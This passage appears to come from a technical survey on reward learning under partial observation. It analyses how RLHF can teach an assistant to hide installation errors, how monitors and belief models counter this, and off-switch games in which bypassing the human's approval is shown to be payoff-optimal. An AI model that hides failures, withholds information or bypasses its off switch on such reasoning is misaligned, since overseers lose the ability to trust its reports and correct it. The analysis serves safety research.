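A more suspicious evaluator doesn't solve the problem. When p = 0.1, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but an evaluator with h = 0.9 will probably mistake this for a hidden failure. RLHF then produces a policy that attempts an installation with little chance of success and logs the result. This is overjustification, because the evaluator no longer underestimates the assistant but the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

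When p is above 0 but below one third, the best policy is to stop, but ordinary RLHF does not learn to do so at any level of suspicion. An attempt with hidden errors either leaves the same log as stopping or produces a visible success, so it always looks better on average than stopping, however bad a hidden failure is.

In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal installation logs only errors, so if only Python appears in the log, either NumPy was installed or the assistant stopped after installing Python. A verbose installation also logs success, but the evaluator dislikes the extra text. With p = 0.5 and a penalty of 1 for verbose output, the normal installation is best.

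If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success, RLHF produces a policy that stops after Python and still gets credit for NumPy. At 10% confidence, RLHF produces verbose logging. The simulations here matched the predicted threshold except in four settings, where training produced verbose logging although the theory predicted stopping.

### What remains unknown when the learner models the evaluator

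Suppose that the learner knows the evaluator's belief matrix B and takes it into account. With unlimited comparisons, it can find which return functions are compatible with the feedback:

1. The choice probabilities reveal the difference between any two entries of BG, so they determine BG up to a constant.
2. Another return function G̃ fits the feedback if BG̃ and BG differ by a constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so B turns the constant vector c into c. Therefore B(G̃ − G − c) = 0, which means that G̃ − G − c is in ker B.
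3. Both return functions come from rewards for individual states. Let Γ be the matrix that turns such rewards into returns, and let im Γ be the set of all returns it can produce. This set includes the constants, so G̃ − G − c is in it too.

The compatible return functions are therefore exactly those of the form G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. The feedback determines the return function up to a constant if and only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

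Noise alone does not necessarily make feedback ambiguous. In one example, an evaluator compares two actions and believes with probability 2/3 that the action they seem to see is the real one. If the actions are worth −1 and 2, their expected values to the evaluator are 0 and 1. The noise shrinks the difference from 3 to 1, but a learner that is given the probability can recover the original difference by multiplying by 3.

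When two trajectories always produce the same observations, the learner can infer only a weighted average of their returns from the feedback. If the observation function merges trajectories like this, B has fewer rows than columns, so ker B contains nonzero vectors. The learner can then recover the returns only if rewards for individual states connect the merged trajectories to others that the evaluator can distinguish.

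The NumPy example has such a connection. The evaluator can't distinguish "install Python and stop" from "install Python, then NumPy without a message". But they can recognise three other trajectories: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy without Python, and installing Python but failing to install NumPy. Because returns are sums of rewards,

G(Python, stop) = G(Python, NumPy fails) + G(nothing) − G(NumPy fails).

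The learner can calculate the return on the left from the other three. The feedback on the ambiguous log then gives the return of the silent success, so no ambiguity remains.

In the CUDA example, an empty log is also ambiguous, because the assistant may have done nothing or may have hidden a failed attempt, so the learner can't use the same calculation. There are eight trajectories but only five possible logs, which leaves three independent ways to change the returns without changing the feedback. The requirement that returns come from state rewards removes one, leaving two. The first changes the values of a successful CUDA installation with logged errors and a successful one with hidden errors. The second changes the values of stopping and of a hidden failure.

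Hidden states can also be distinguished by how long they last. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, two states look the same, but the evaluator assigns them different probabilities after a short stay than after a long one. The short and long stays therefore give two different weighted averages of the states' values, which are enough to calculate both values.

### A test of the correction

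Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. They trained one reward model on the usual assumption of full observation and another that took the evaluator's beliefs into account. They then calculated the best policy for each.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
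| CUDA | 0.5 | hidden failure: 0.5 | hide errors | hide errors | log errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | hidden failure: 0.9 | log errors | stop | stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | silent success: 0.9 | stop | normal installation | normal installation |
| NumPy | 0.5 | silent success: 0.1 | verbose installation | normal installation | normal installation |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. The return function is ambiguous in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck.

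The failure in the first case comes from the CUDA ambiguity. Suppose that when the log reports a success, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the assistant would have logged or hidden an error. The learner can then add any amount to the value of a success with hidden errors, subtract the same amount from the value of one with logged errors, and still fit every comparison perfectly. With p = 0.5, any amount above 0.5 makes hiding errors the better policy. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the simulation already used exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. All ten training runs produced the same policy.

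Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can even make the result worse. Suppose that actions a and b look the same and are both worth 1, while c looks different and is worth 2. An evaluator who considers a and b equally likely values their shared observation at 1, so ordinary RLHF correctly chooses c. But values of 5 for a and −3 for b fit the feedback equally well, and a learner that models the evaluator's beliefs could settle on these values and choose a. Such a learner therefore also needs a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback, such as avoiding actions whose value the feedback does not determine. Lang and colleagues leave this to future work.

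### How much the evaluator has to know

The installation example assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while training changes the policy. If the evaluator knew the exact policy and how the environment works, and updated by Bayes' rule, J_obs would equal J. For example, if they knew that the assistant always hides errors, they would recognise every log that mentions only the drivers as a failure worth −5. With p = 0.5, the apparent return would then be (11 − 5)/2 = 3, the true return. In other problems, the evaluator could still misjudge single trajectories, but these errors would average to zero. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, because the evaluator would have to know in advance what their feedback is supposed to teach.

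Different feedback can't always correct for the missing information. In another example, each of three actions a, b and c normally leads to an outcome of the same name, but c occasionally leads to outcome a. Action c is the best choice, but no feedback can make ordinary RLHF favour it, because outcomes b and c look the same to the evaluator and so have to get the same reward. If this reward is higher than the reward for outcome a, training favours action b, which never leads to a. If it is lower, training favours action a.

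A learner that models the evaluator will get some of the evaluator's beliefs wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the bound weakens as two returns become harder to distinguish. Suppose that, in the noisy example with two actions, the evaluator's belief in the right action is 51% instead of 2/3. The noise then shrinks the apparent difference in value to a fiftieth of its true size. A learner that assumed 52% would infer half the true difference, and one that assumed 49% would get the order of the two actions wrong.

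Another difficulty is that people don't form probabilities over entire trajectories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a trajectory by a list of features, such as how well a robot completed its task. The return is a weighted sum of these features, and the evaluator's feedback is a sum with the same weights over the features the evaluator believes are present. The learner has to infer the weights.

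Their general formula for the ambiguity is Λ(ker ℰ ∩ V), where ℰ maps the weights to feedback, Λ maps the weights to returns, and V contains the weights that the learner considers possible. The trajectory model is a special case. Outside knowledge can make V smaller, just as knowing how often the check misses a corruption helped the reader of the backup log.

The ambiguity disappears if every possible trajectory's list of features is a weighted sum of the lists that the evaluator believes in after different observations. This condition can hold even if those beliefs are wrong about the trajectories that produced the observations.

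Lang and Forré cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand. The evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand because they believed it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew about this mistake could correctly conclude that the evaluators value grasping. To learn how they value a hand that is only in front of the ball, the learner would need an observation that makes them believe this is what they are seeing, such as a view from the side.

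The learner still has to know which features the evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that a different model can replace the true one if it has no ambiguity and can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. A model meets the second condition if a linear translation from its features to the evaluator's also matches its beliefs to the evaluator's. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but doesn't test this. Representing only the true returns and the feedback the evaluator actually gives isn't enough. A model with the single feature "goodness" can do that, but specifying it would require already knowing the return of every trajectory.

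### A monitor that reads the whole trajectory

Li, Liu and colleagues (*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, 2026) object that belief models like Lang and colleagues' must be specified by hand and don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They don't change what the evaluator sees, but add a monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory and writes a critique. A fixed verifier gives the critique a score of c if it correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c otherwise. The monitor's payoff is this score, and the agent's is its apparent reward minus λ times the score.

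An equilibrium consists of a monitor that writes the highest-scoring critique for every possible trajectory and an agent that does as well as it can against this monitor. Li and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has one. With a perfect verifier, the monitor is accurate and the agent honest in every equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- some policy with the highest true return involves no deception;
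- for every deceptive policy, the expected penalty exceeds the extra apparent reward it gains from the evaluator's errors.

An imperfect verifier is also acceptable if its average score for any critique is off by less than c/2 and the penalties remain large enough. The correct critique beats every other by at least c, so errors of this size can't change which one scores highest. In practice, a developer will find it hard to check that the penalties are large enough, because the gain from the evaluator's errors depends on the true return, which is unknown to them.

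Li and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in this way. In role-playing tasks, they report 26.0% better results at reducing deception than the strongest competing method. They also report improvements in completing tasks without deception, of 15.3% on a search benchmark and 39.8% on a shopping benchmark. The benefits persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. Training only approximates the equilibrium, so these results don't confirm that the theorems' conditions held.

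The method assumes that the monitor receives a full record of the trajectory. This is realistic if the evaluator merely lacks time to read the record. In the CUDA example, a record of the assistant's commands would be enough, because a command that discards errors, followed by no success message, means the installation failed. If the record contains only the log, the monitor can't distinguish a hidden failure from a decision to stop any better than the evaluator can.

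## When the observed system affects what the observer sees

The assistant in the CUDA example could add an instruction that kept error messages out of the log. What the evaluator saw therefore depended on the assistant's action as well as on the state. If O(o | s, a) is the probability of observation o when the state is s and the assistant takes action a, the evaluator's kernel is

P(o | s) = Σ π(a | s) O(o | s, a),

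where the sum runs over the assistant's actions and π(a | s) is the probability that its policy leads to action a in state s. To interpret an observation, the evaluator therefore needs a model of the policy.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the backup program sometimes writes "done" although it has noticed a corruption, and does so with probability q. Then

P(corrupt | "done") = (0.04 + 0.06q) / (0.94 + 0.06q).

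If the log shows no error, the probability that one occurred is 4.3% for a program that never hides errors and 10% for one that always does. A reader who considered the two kinds of program equally likely before reading the log should put the probability at 7.2%. A single "error" line would rule out the kind that always hides errors.

The section on selected reports applied the same calculation to a reporter with a fixed habit. But an assistant chooses its policy for a purpose, and the human can choose a policy in response, so the two are playing a game.

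### Assistance games with partial observations

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which a human and an AI assistant want the same thing. A partially observable assistance game is a two-player Dec-POMDP in which the human and the assistant share a reward that depends on the human's preferences, θ. Only the human observes θ, and each player's actions can change what the other sees next. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected return of any pair, and a best response has the highest expected return given the other player's policy.

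In such a game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs even if the assistant hides things. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements that the human considers 70% likely are true. To prove this result, Emmons and colleagues treat the assistant as part of the human's environment. They enlarge the state to include all world states so far, everything the assistant has observed and its last action. The assistant's policy then becomes part of the transition probabilities, and the human can update a belief over the enlarged states as in any POMDP.

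The same construction works in the other direction. If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant has an ordinary single-agent POMDP to solve, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant should conclude from a human action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each possible goal.

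If the assistant changes its policy between games, the human also needs to know the rule for those changes. A human who doesn't know the policy can use a prior over policies, and the resulting beliefs are calibrated if the prior is. Hiding an observation makes such a human less certain but doesn't mislead them on average, so Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" rather than deception.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The reader of a log that always shows "done" is perfectly calibrated at 10% but learns nothing from the log. Also, few people know the policy of the AI system they use or have a calibrated prior over its possible policies.

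### What counts as interference

An action of the assistant interferes with observations if the assistant has an alternative that

- has the same effect on the next state and the immediate reward;
- gives the human a strictly more informative signal about the state, whatever the human does at the same time.

A signal is "more informative" than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the other is a garbling of it. The requirement of equal effects excludes cases where the assistant gives up some information to get a better result, for example by choosing a faster installation that logs less.

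An assistant that shares the human's goals often has a reason to reveal errors. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the human should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. This assistant reveals errors because it maximises the true payoff, whereas RLHF favoured hiding them (deceptive inflation).

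More generally, if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human can work out everything the assistant observes from their own observations, then some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes, and replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The human garbles the new signal before acting on it. The human then acts as before, so the payoff is the same.

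### Hiding options to convey private information

An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what a human sees in order to convey that information. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, a human asks for a list of ten CUDA versions. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list. The human then picks one version and gets a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible.

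The assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version. The human can then pick anything on the shortened list and succeed every time. With the complete list, the human would succeed only about 53% of the time if all combinations with at least one working version are equally likely, as Emmons and colleagues assume. The assistant's only action that doesn't interfere is to remove nothing, so every optimal policy pair in this game requires interference.

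The human does better with a list from which the assistant has removed true entries. This is consistent with the result that free information can't hurt a single decision maker, because that result compares two sources of information, and a single action of the assistant is not a source. If the assistant always removed version 3, whatever it knew, the shortened list would be a garbling of the complete one and could not help. But the assistant removes version 3 exactly when that version is incompatible, so its absence carries information that the complete list lacks. No one could produce the shortened list from the complete one without knowing which versions are compatible.

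Emmons and colleagues therefore add a definition for whole policies. A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, the assistant could have followed another rule that had the same effects on states and rewards but gave the human a strictly more informative signal. This definition assesses the signal from the perspective of someone who knows the rule. At least one optimal policy pair never interferes in this sense, which extends the single-agent result to two players with a common payoff.

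The proof again relies on imitation. At each step, we choose the optimal rule that leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. If a more informative rule had the same effects, the human could garble its signal to imitate the chosen rule and do equally well, so the more informative rule would also be optimal. But it would leave less uncertainty, which contradicts the choice.

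Two other examples show how far the definitions can diverge. In the first, a display shows a random number below zero when it is cold outside and a random number above zero when it is warm. An assistant overwrites the number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each of its actions interferes with observation, yet the human learns more than before. In the second, an assistant knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle. The only effect of trying it would have been to show the human that the door is locked, so not trying it counts as interference, even though the assistant hasn't touched any display or log.

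If the assistant can communicate everything it observes without penalty, it no longer needs to interfere to convey what it knows. In the CUDA example, it could show the complete list and name a compatible version. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

### Changing the options to learn a preference

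The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, a human chooses between two computers in a cluster. Some computers use graphics processors (GPUs) and others use ordinary processors (CPUs) from either AMD or Intel. The human cares a little about the CPU brand and a lot about whether the machine uses GPUs or CPUs, but the assistant doesn't know which options the human prefers. Later, the assistant has to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the human.

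Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines. If the human sees this and picks the preferred brand, they gain 1, but the assistant doesn't learn whether they prefer CPUs or GPUs. It has to guess this when it chooses for them later, and a correct guess is worth 10. If the assistant instead makes one computer look like a GPU machine, the human's choice reveals this stronger preference. The human then gets the preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right. If all preferences are equally likely, the expected total rises from 6 to 10.5.

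The assistant here interferes at the policy level too, since the human simply receives worse information about the computers. The game does have an optimal pair without interference, in which the human uses the choice between the two CPU machines as a code, picking the first to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". This also yields 10.5, but both players must agree on the code in advance, and the human has to ignore their own preference between the machines on offer. If the human just picks the better computer, the assistant has a reason to interfere.

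Messages from the human to the assistant remove this reason, but messages from the assistant to the human don't, because the assistant is the one that lacks information. With free channels in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the human acts in this simple way and the assistant never interferes. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that could ask the human, but makes so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

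### Hiding details from someone who makes mistakes

A further incentive exists even if neither player has private information. Emmons and colleagues model an imperfect human as Boltzmann-rational, which extends the RLHF evaluator's choice rule to any number of options. The human chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected payoff. The human makes fewer mistakes when β is larger or the options differ more in value.

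Suppose one of two command-line flags is better. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page tells the human which flag is better and by how much, while a short summary tells them only which is better. After reading the summary, the human compares an expected 4 with 0. After reading the manual, they compare either 1 or 7 with 0. With β = 1, the expected payoffs are

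- summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93;
- manual: ½ (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) ≈ 3.86.

The summary is better because the human who knows the difference is only 1 picks the wrong flag 27% of the time. Emmons and colleagues also mention that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation does not include its length.

The advantage depends on the numbers. With β = 0.5, the same human gets about 3.71 from the manual and 3.52 from the summary, because the manual makes the choice clearer when 7 is at stake, and that now matters more. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β some game exists where the assistant should hide details, but this doesn't mean it should always hide them from people who make mistakes. The model also depends on the human's error rate falling as the stakes rise, and the researchers call for tests with real people.

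### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game to see how these incentives compete. In the game, a human chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant's only action is to hide products. It hides those with the lowest second quality, counting each one it can't see as 0.5. The human then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the first qualities that are still visible.

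When an assistant sees the second quality of each of two products, one can calculate the expected payoffs exactly at the two extremes of human rationality.

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human picks the highest visible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products and so make the choice itself, even though it knows little. But it should hide only one when the human chooses well, because each hidden product also removes something the human knew. Simulations with 30,000 trials per setting and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 show the same pattern.

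The assistant has a stronger incentive to hide products when it has more private information. If it sees none of the second qualities and the human picks the highest visible value, each hidden product lowers the payoff, from 1.33 with none hidden to 1.00 with four. If it sees all five, the payoff is highest, at 1.42, when it hides two or three. The simulated human infers nothing from a missing product, and Emmons and colleagues tested only this one game. The experiment therefore illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is for real assistants.

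### An assistant that can bypass its off switch

Asking for permission also changes what the human observes, because the human learns that the assistant chose to ask. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an assistant can act, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide. The assistant always does best by waiting, because it is unsure what the human wants, while the human is rational and knows everything relevant.

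Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything. In their version:

1. Chance selects a state, and the human and the assistant each receive their own observation.
2. The assistant acts directly, shuts down or waits.
3. If it waits, the human either approves the action or turns the assistant off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

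Waiting costs nothing, and both players know the rules of the game.

In the main example, an assistant has a program for deleting files, and the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant knows whether the program is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program gives a payoff of 0, and running it gives the following payoffs.

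| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the average payoff of running the program is −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is +2, so the human approves. The expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The human again refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff is

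(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The human gives the same answers under both policies. The second is better because the human with version 1.0 no longer blocks legacy code that would have worked. Together with the human's answers, it forms the only optimal policy pair, so an assistant that shares the goals of a rational human should sometimes bypass the off switch. If the assistant could instead wait and tell the human which kind of code it has, the human would approve only the two good combinations, and the payoff would be 8/4 = 2.

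### When more information reduces deference

Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the human already observes. The assistant can then wait every time without lowering the payoff. If instead the human's observations are redundant, the assistant never needs to wait. In both cases, the better informed player can make the decision alone, even without knowing the full state. An assistant that can send the human everything it observes can therefore always wait.

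One might therefore expect the assistant to wait more often as the human becomes better informed. A second variant of the file game has three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to wait with both types. The human approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

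A human who sees the full version number could also approve type B on version 1.1, but only if they know the type. The assistant can reveal it by waiting for approval only with type B and running type A immediately. The human then approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an expected payoff of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Waiting with both types would give only 7/6. The better informed human therefore gets a higher payoff but decides half as often.

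Making the assistant less informed can have the same effect. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program. Only the human knows whether they are a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The assistant should wait when there are few or some bugs and act directly when there are many. When it waits, the novice approves and the expert refuses, so the assistant acts only in the good combinations of user and bug count, and the payoff is 11/6. If the assistant can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should wait only when there are few bugs and act directly otherwise. This lowers the payoff to 10/6, because the assistant also acts when an expert has some bugs and would have refused. Always waiting would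 give 9/6.

In these examples, extra information never lowers the best achievable payoff, and Garber and colleagues derive from earlier work in game theory that this is true in general. The guarantee requires that the less informed version add noise to each player's observations separately, apart from any shared randomness. Suppose the human and the assistant each see one of two coins, and an action gains 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. Their best expected payoff is 3/4. If the human is instead told only whether the coins differ, and the assistant sees nothing, it rises to 1. The new observation is a garbling of the two old ones taken together, but it tells the human whether the coins differ, which neither player could tell from one coin.

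Better information changes the sets of states in which the two players can make the action go ahead. They choose the best available set, which may require the assistant to wait more or less often than before.

Limited messages can also reduce deference. In one game, the assistant makes one of three observations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it can choose between two messages, it waits only after the rare observations, tells the human which one it made, and acts directly after the common one. With three messages, it can report everything and always waits again. (With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues print, a policy that always waits does equally well in the middle case, but increasing one payoff by half breaks the tie.)

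### A human who ignores the request itself

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides as if the assistant's request revealed nothing. The surprising effects on deference remain, and this human can even get a lower payoff from knowing more. The following example uses invented payoffs and the same setup as the second file game.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −3 | 0 |
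| Version 1.1 | −4 | +5 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit, they approve on version 2.0 and refuse otherwise. The assistant can run type B at once and wait for approval with type A, which gives an average payoff of (0 + 5 + 3 + 3)/6 = 11/6. If the human sees the full number, they also approve on version 1.1, because the average payoff there is +0.5. But the assistant needs approval only for type A, which loses 4 on version 1.1. It therefore does better by shutting down whenever it has type A, and the average payoff falls to 8/6. A human who understood that the assistant asks only about type A would refuse on version 1.1 and get 11/6 again.

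An assistant that works with such a human has a reason to hide the last digit of the version number. This resembles the example of the manual and the summary, except that the mistake comes from ignoring the assistant's policy rather than from random errors.

### When the payoffs differ

All of these results assume a shared payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that even then, the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about, so an "optimal" policy that bypasses the off switch could still be undesirable.

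*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the assistant's single payoff with five, in strict order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. The weights on these payoffs differ so much that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. The assistant therefore waits regardless of what each player observes, even if the human sometimes chooses badly. This avoids the effects that Garber and colleagues found.

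This follows almost directly from rewarding the assistant for waiting, and it can lower the payoff. In the first file game, Nayebi's assistant would get a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 if it couldn't send messages. If it could report the type of code, it would get 2, so a good channel to the human greatly reduces the loss from the guarantee. Nayebi also proves that an assistant can satisfy the single-round safety conditions and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the human turns the assistant off whenever the available evidence favours doing so.

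A third party with other goals creates a different problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an informed AI that wants to help a defender makes the defender worse off, because an attacker knows about the AI. To illustrate, suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong, it launches a minor attack and the defender loses 1. The AI can publicly prove that the defender is strong, and the attacker then gives up. But once the attacker expects this proof, it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, and the defender loses 10. The defender's average loss rises from 1 to 5. To prevent this, the AI would have to commit in advance to staying silent. Without that commitment, the attacker would still expect it to speak whenever the defender is strong, because the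 AI gains by doing so.

In a group of AI agents, a well-informed agent may also withhold information for its own benefit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this strategic withholding and compares an agent's messages with a truthful report that preserves everything relevant to the task. By that standard, the assistant that shortens the CUDA list also leaves out true information, but for the human's benefit. An observer who sees only the shortened list can't tell which motive produced it.

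### Real people and repeated rounds

The value of a signal assumes that its user makes the best possible use of it, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misread an AI's recommendations or give them too much or too little weight. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) therefore estimates from data how well people decide with and without a piece of supporting information, and shows it only when the estimated improvement is large enough. On benchmark datasets, this did better than always or never showing the information. In two user studies, people could do better when the learned rule chose what to show them than when they chose for themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. These results support the idea that withholding information can help real people, though they don't test the Boltzmann model.

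Optimal policy pairs also require each player to know what the other will do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) examines how the human and the assistant could learn to coordinate over repeated rounds, with each learning separately. Over T rounds, its algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint payoff, minus a total shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions encode policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only roughly as √T.

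*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, with the off-switch game as its one-step case. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on both sides and a price for asking. In the main example, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. The human operator can't see this and considers it 30% likely. Fetching an item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the expected payoff is

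0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

An operator who relies on this figure would approve the action if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot acts without asking, and the shelf collapses.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, they would stop it. The robot considers it 50% likely that the operator has the preferences described here, but asking would still be worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. The robot has the information and a way to send it, but the request accomplishes nothing unless the operator knows the robot's policy for when to ask.

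In Tong's model, repeated rounds can fix this in two ways. The operator learns from the results of earlier actions whether the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also ask even when it expects approval, because the operator will take the request into account in the next round. The request comes too late to prevent harm in the same round, because the operator decides whether to intervene before learning whether the robot has asked.
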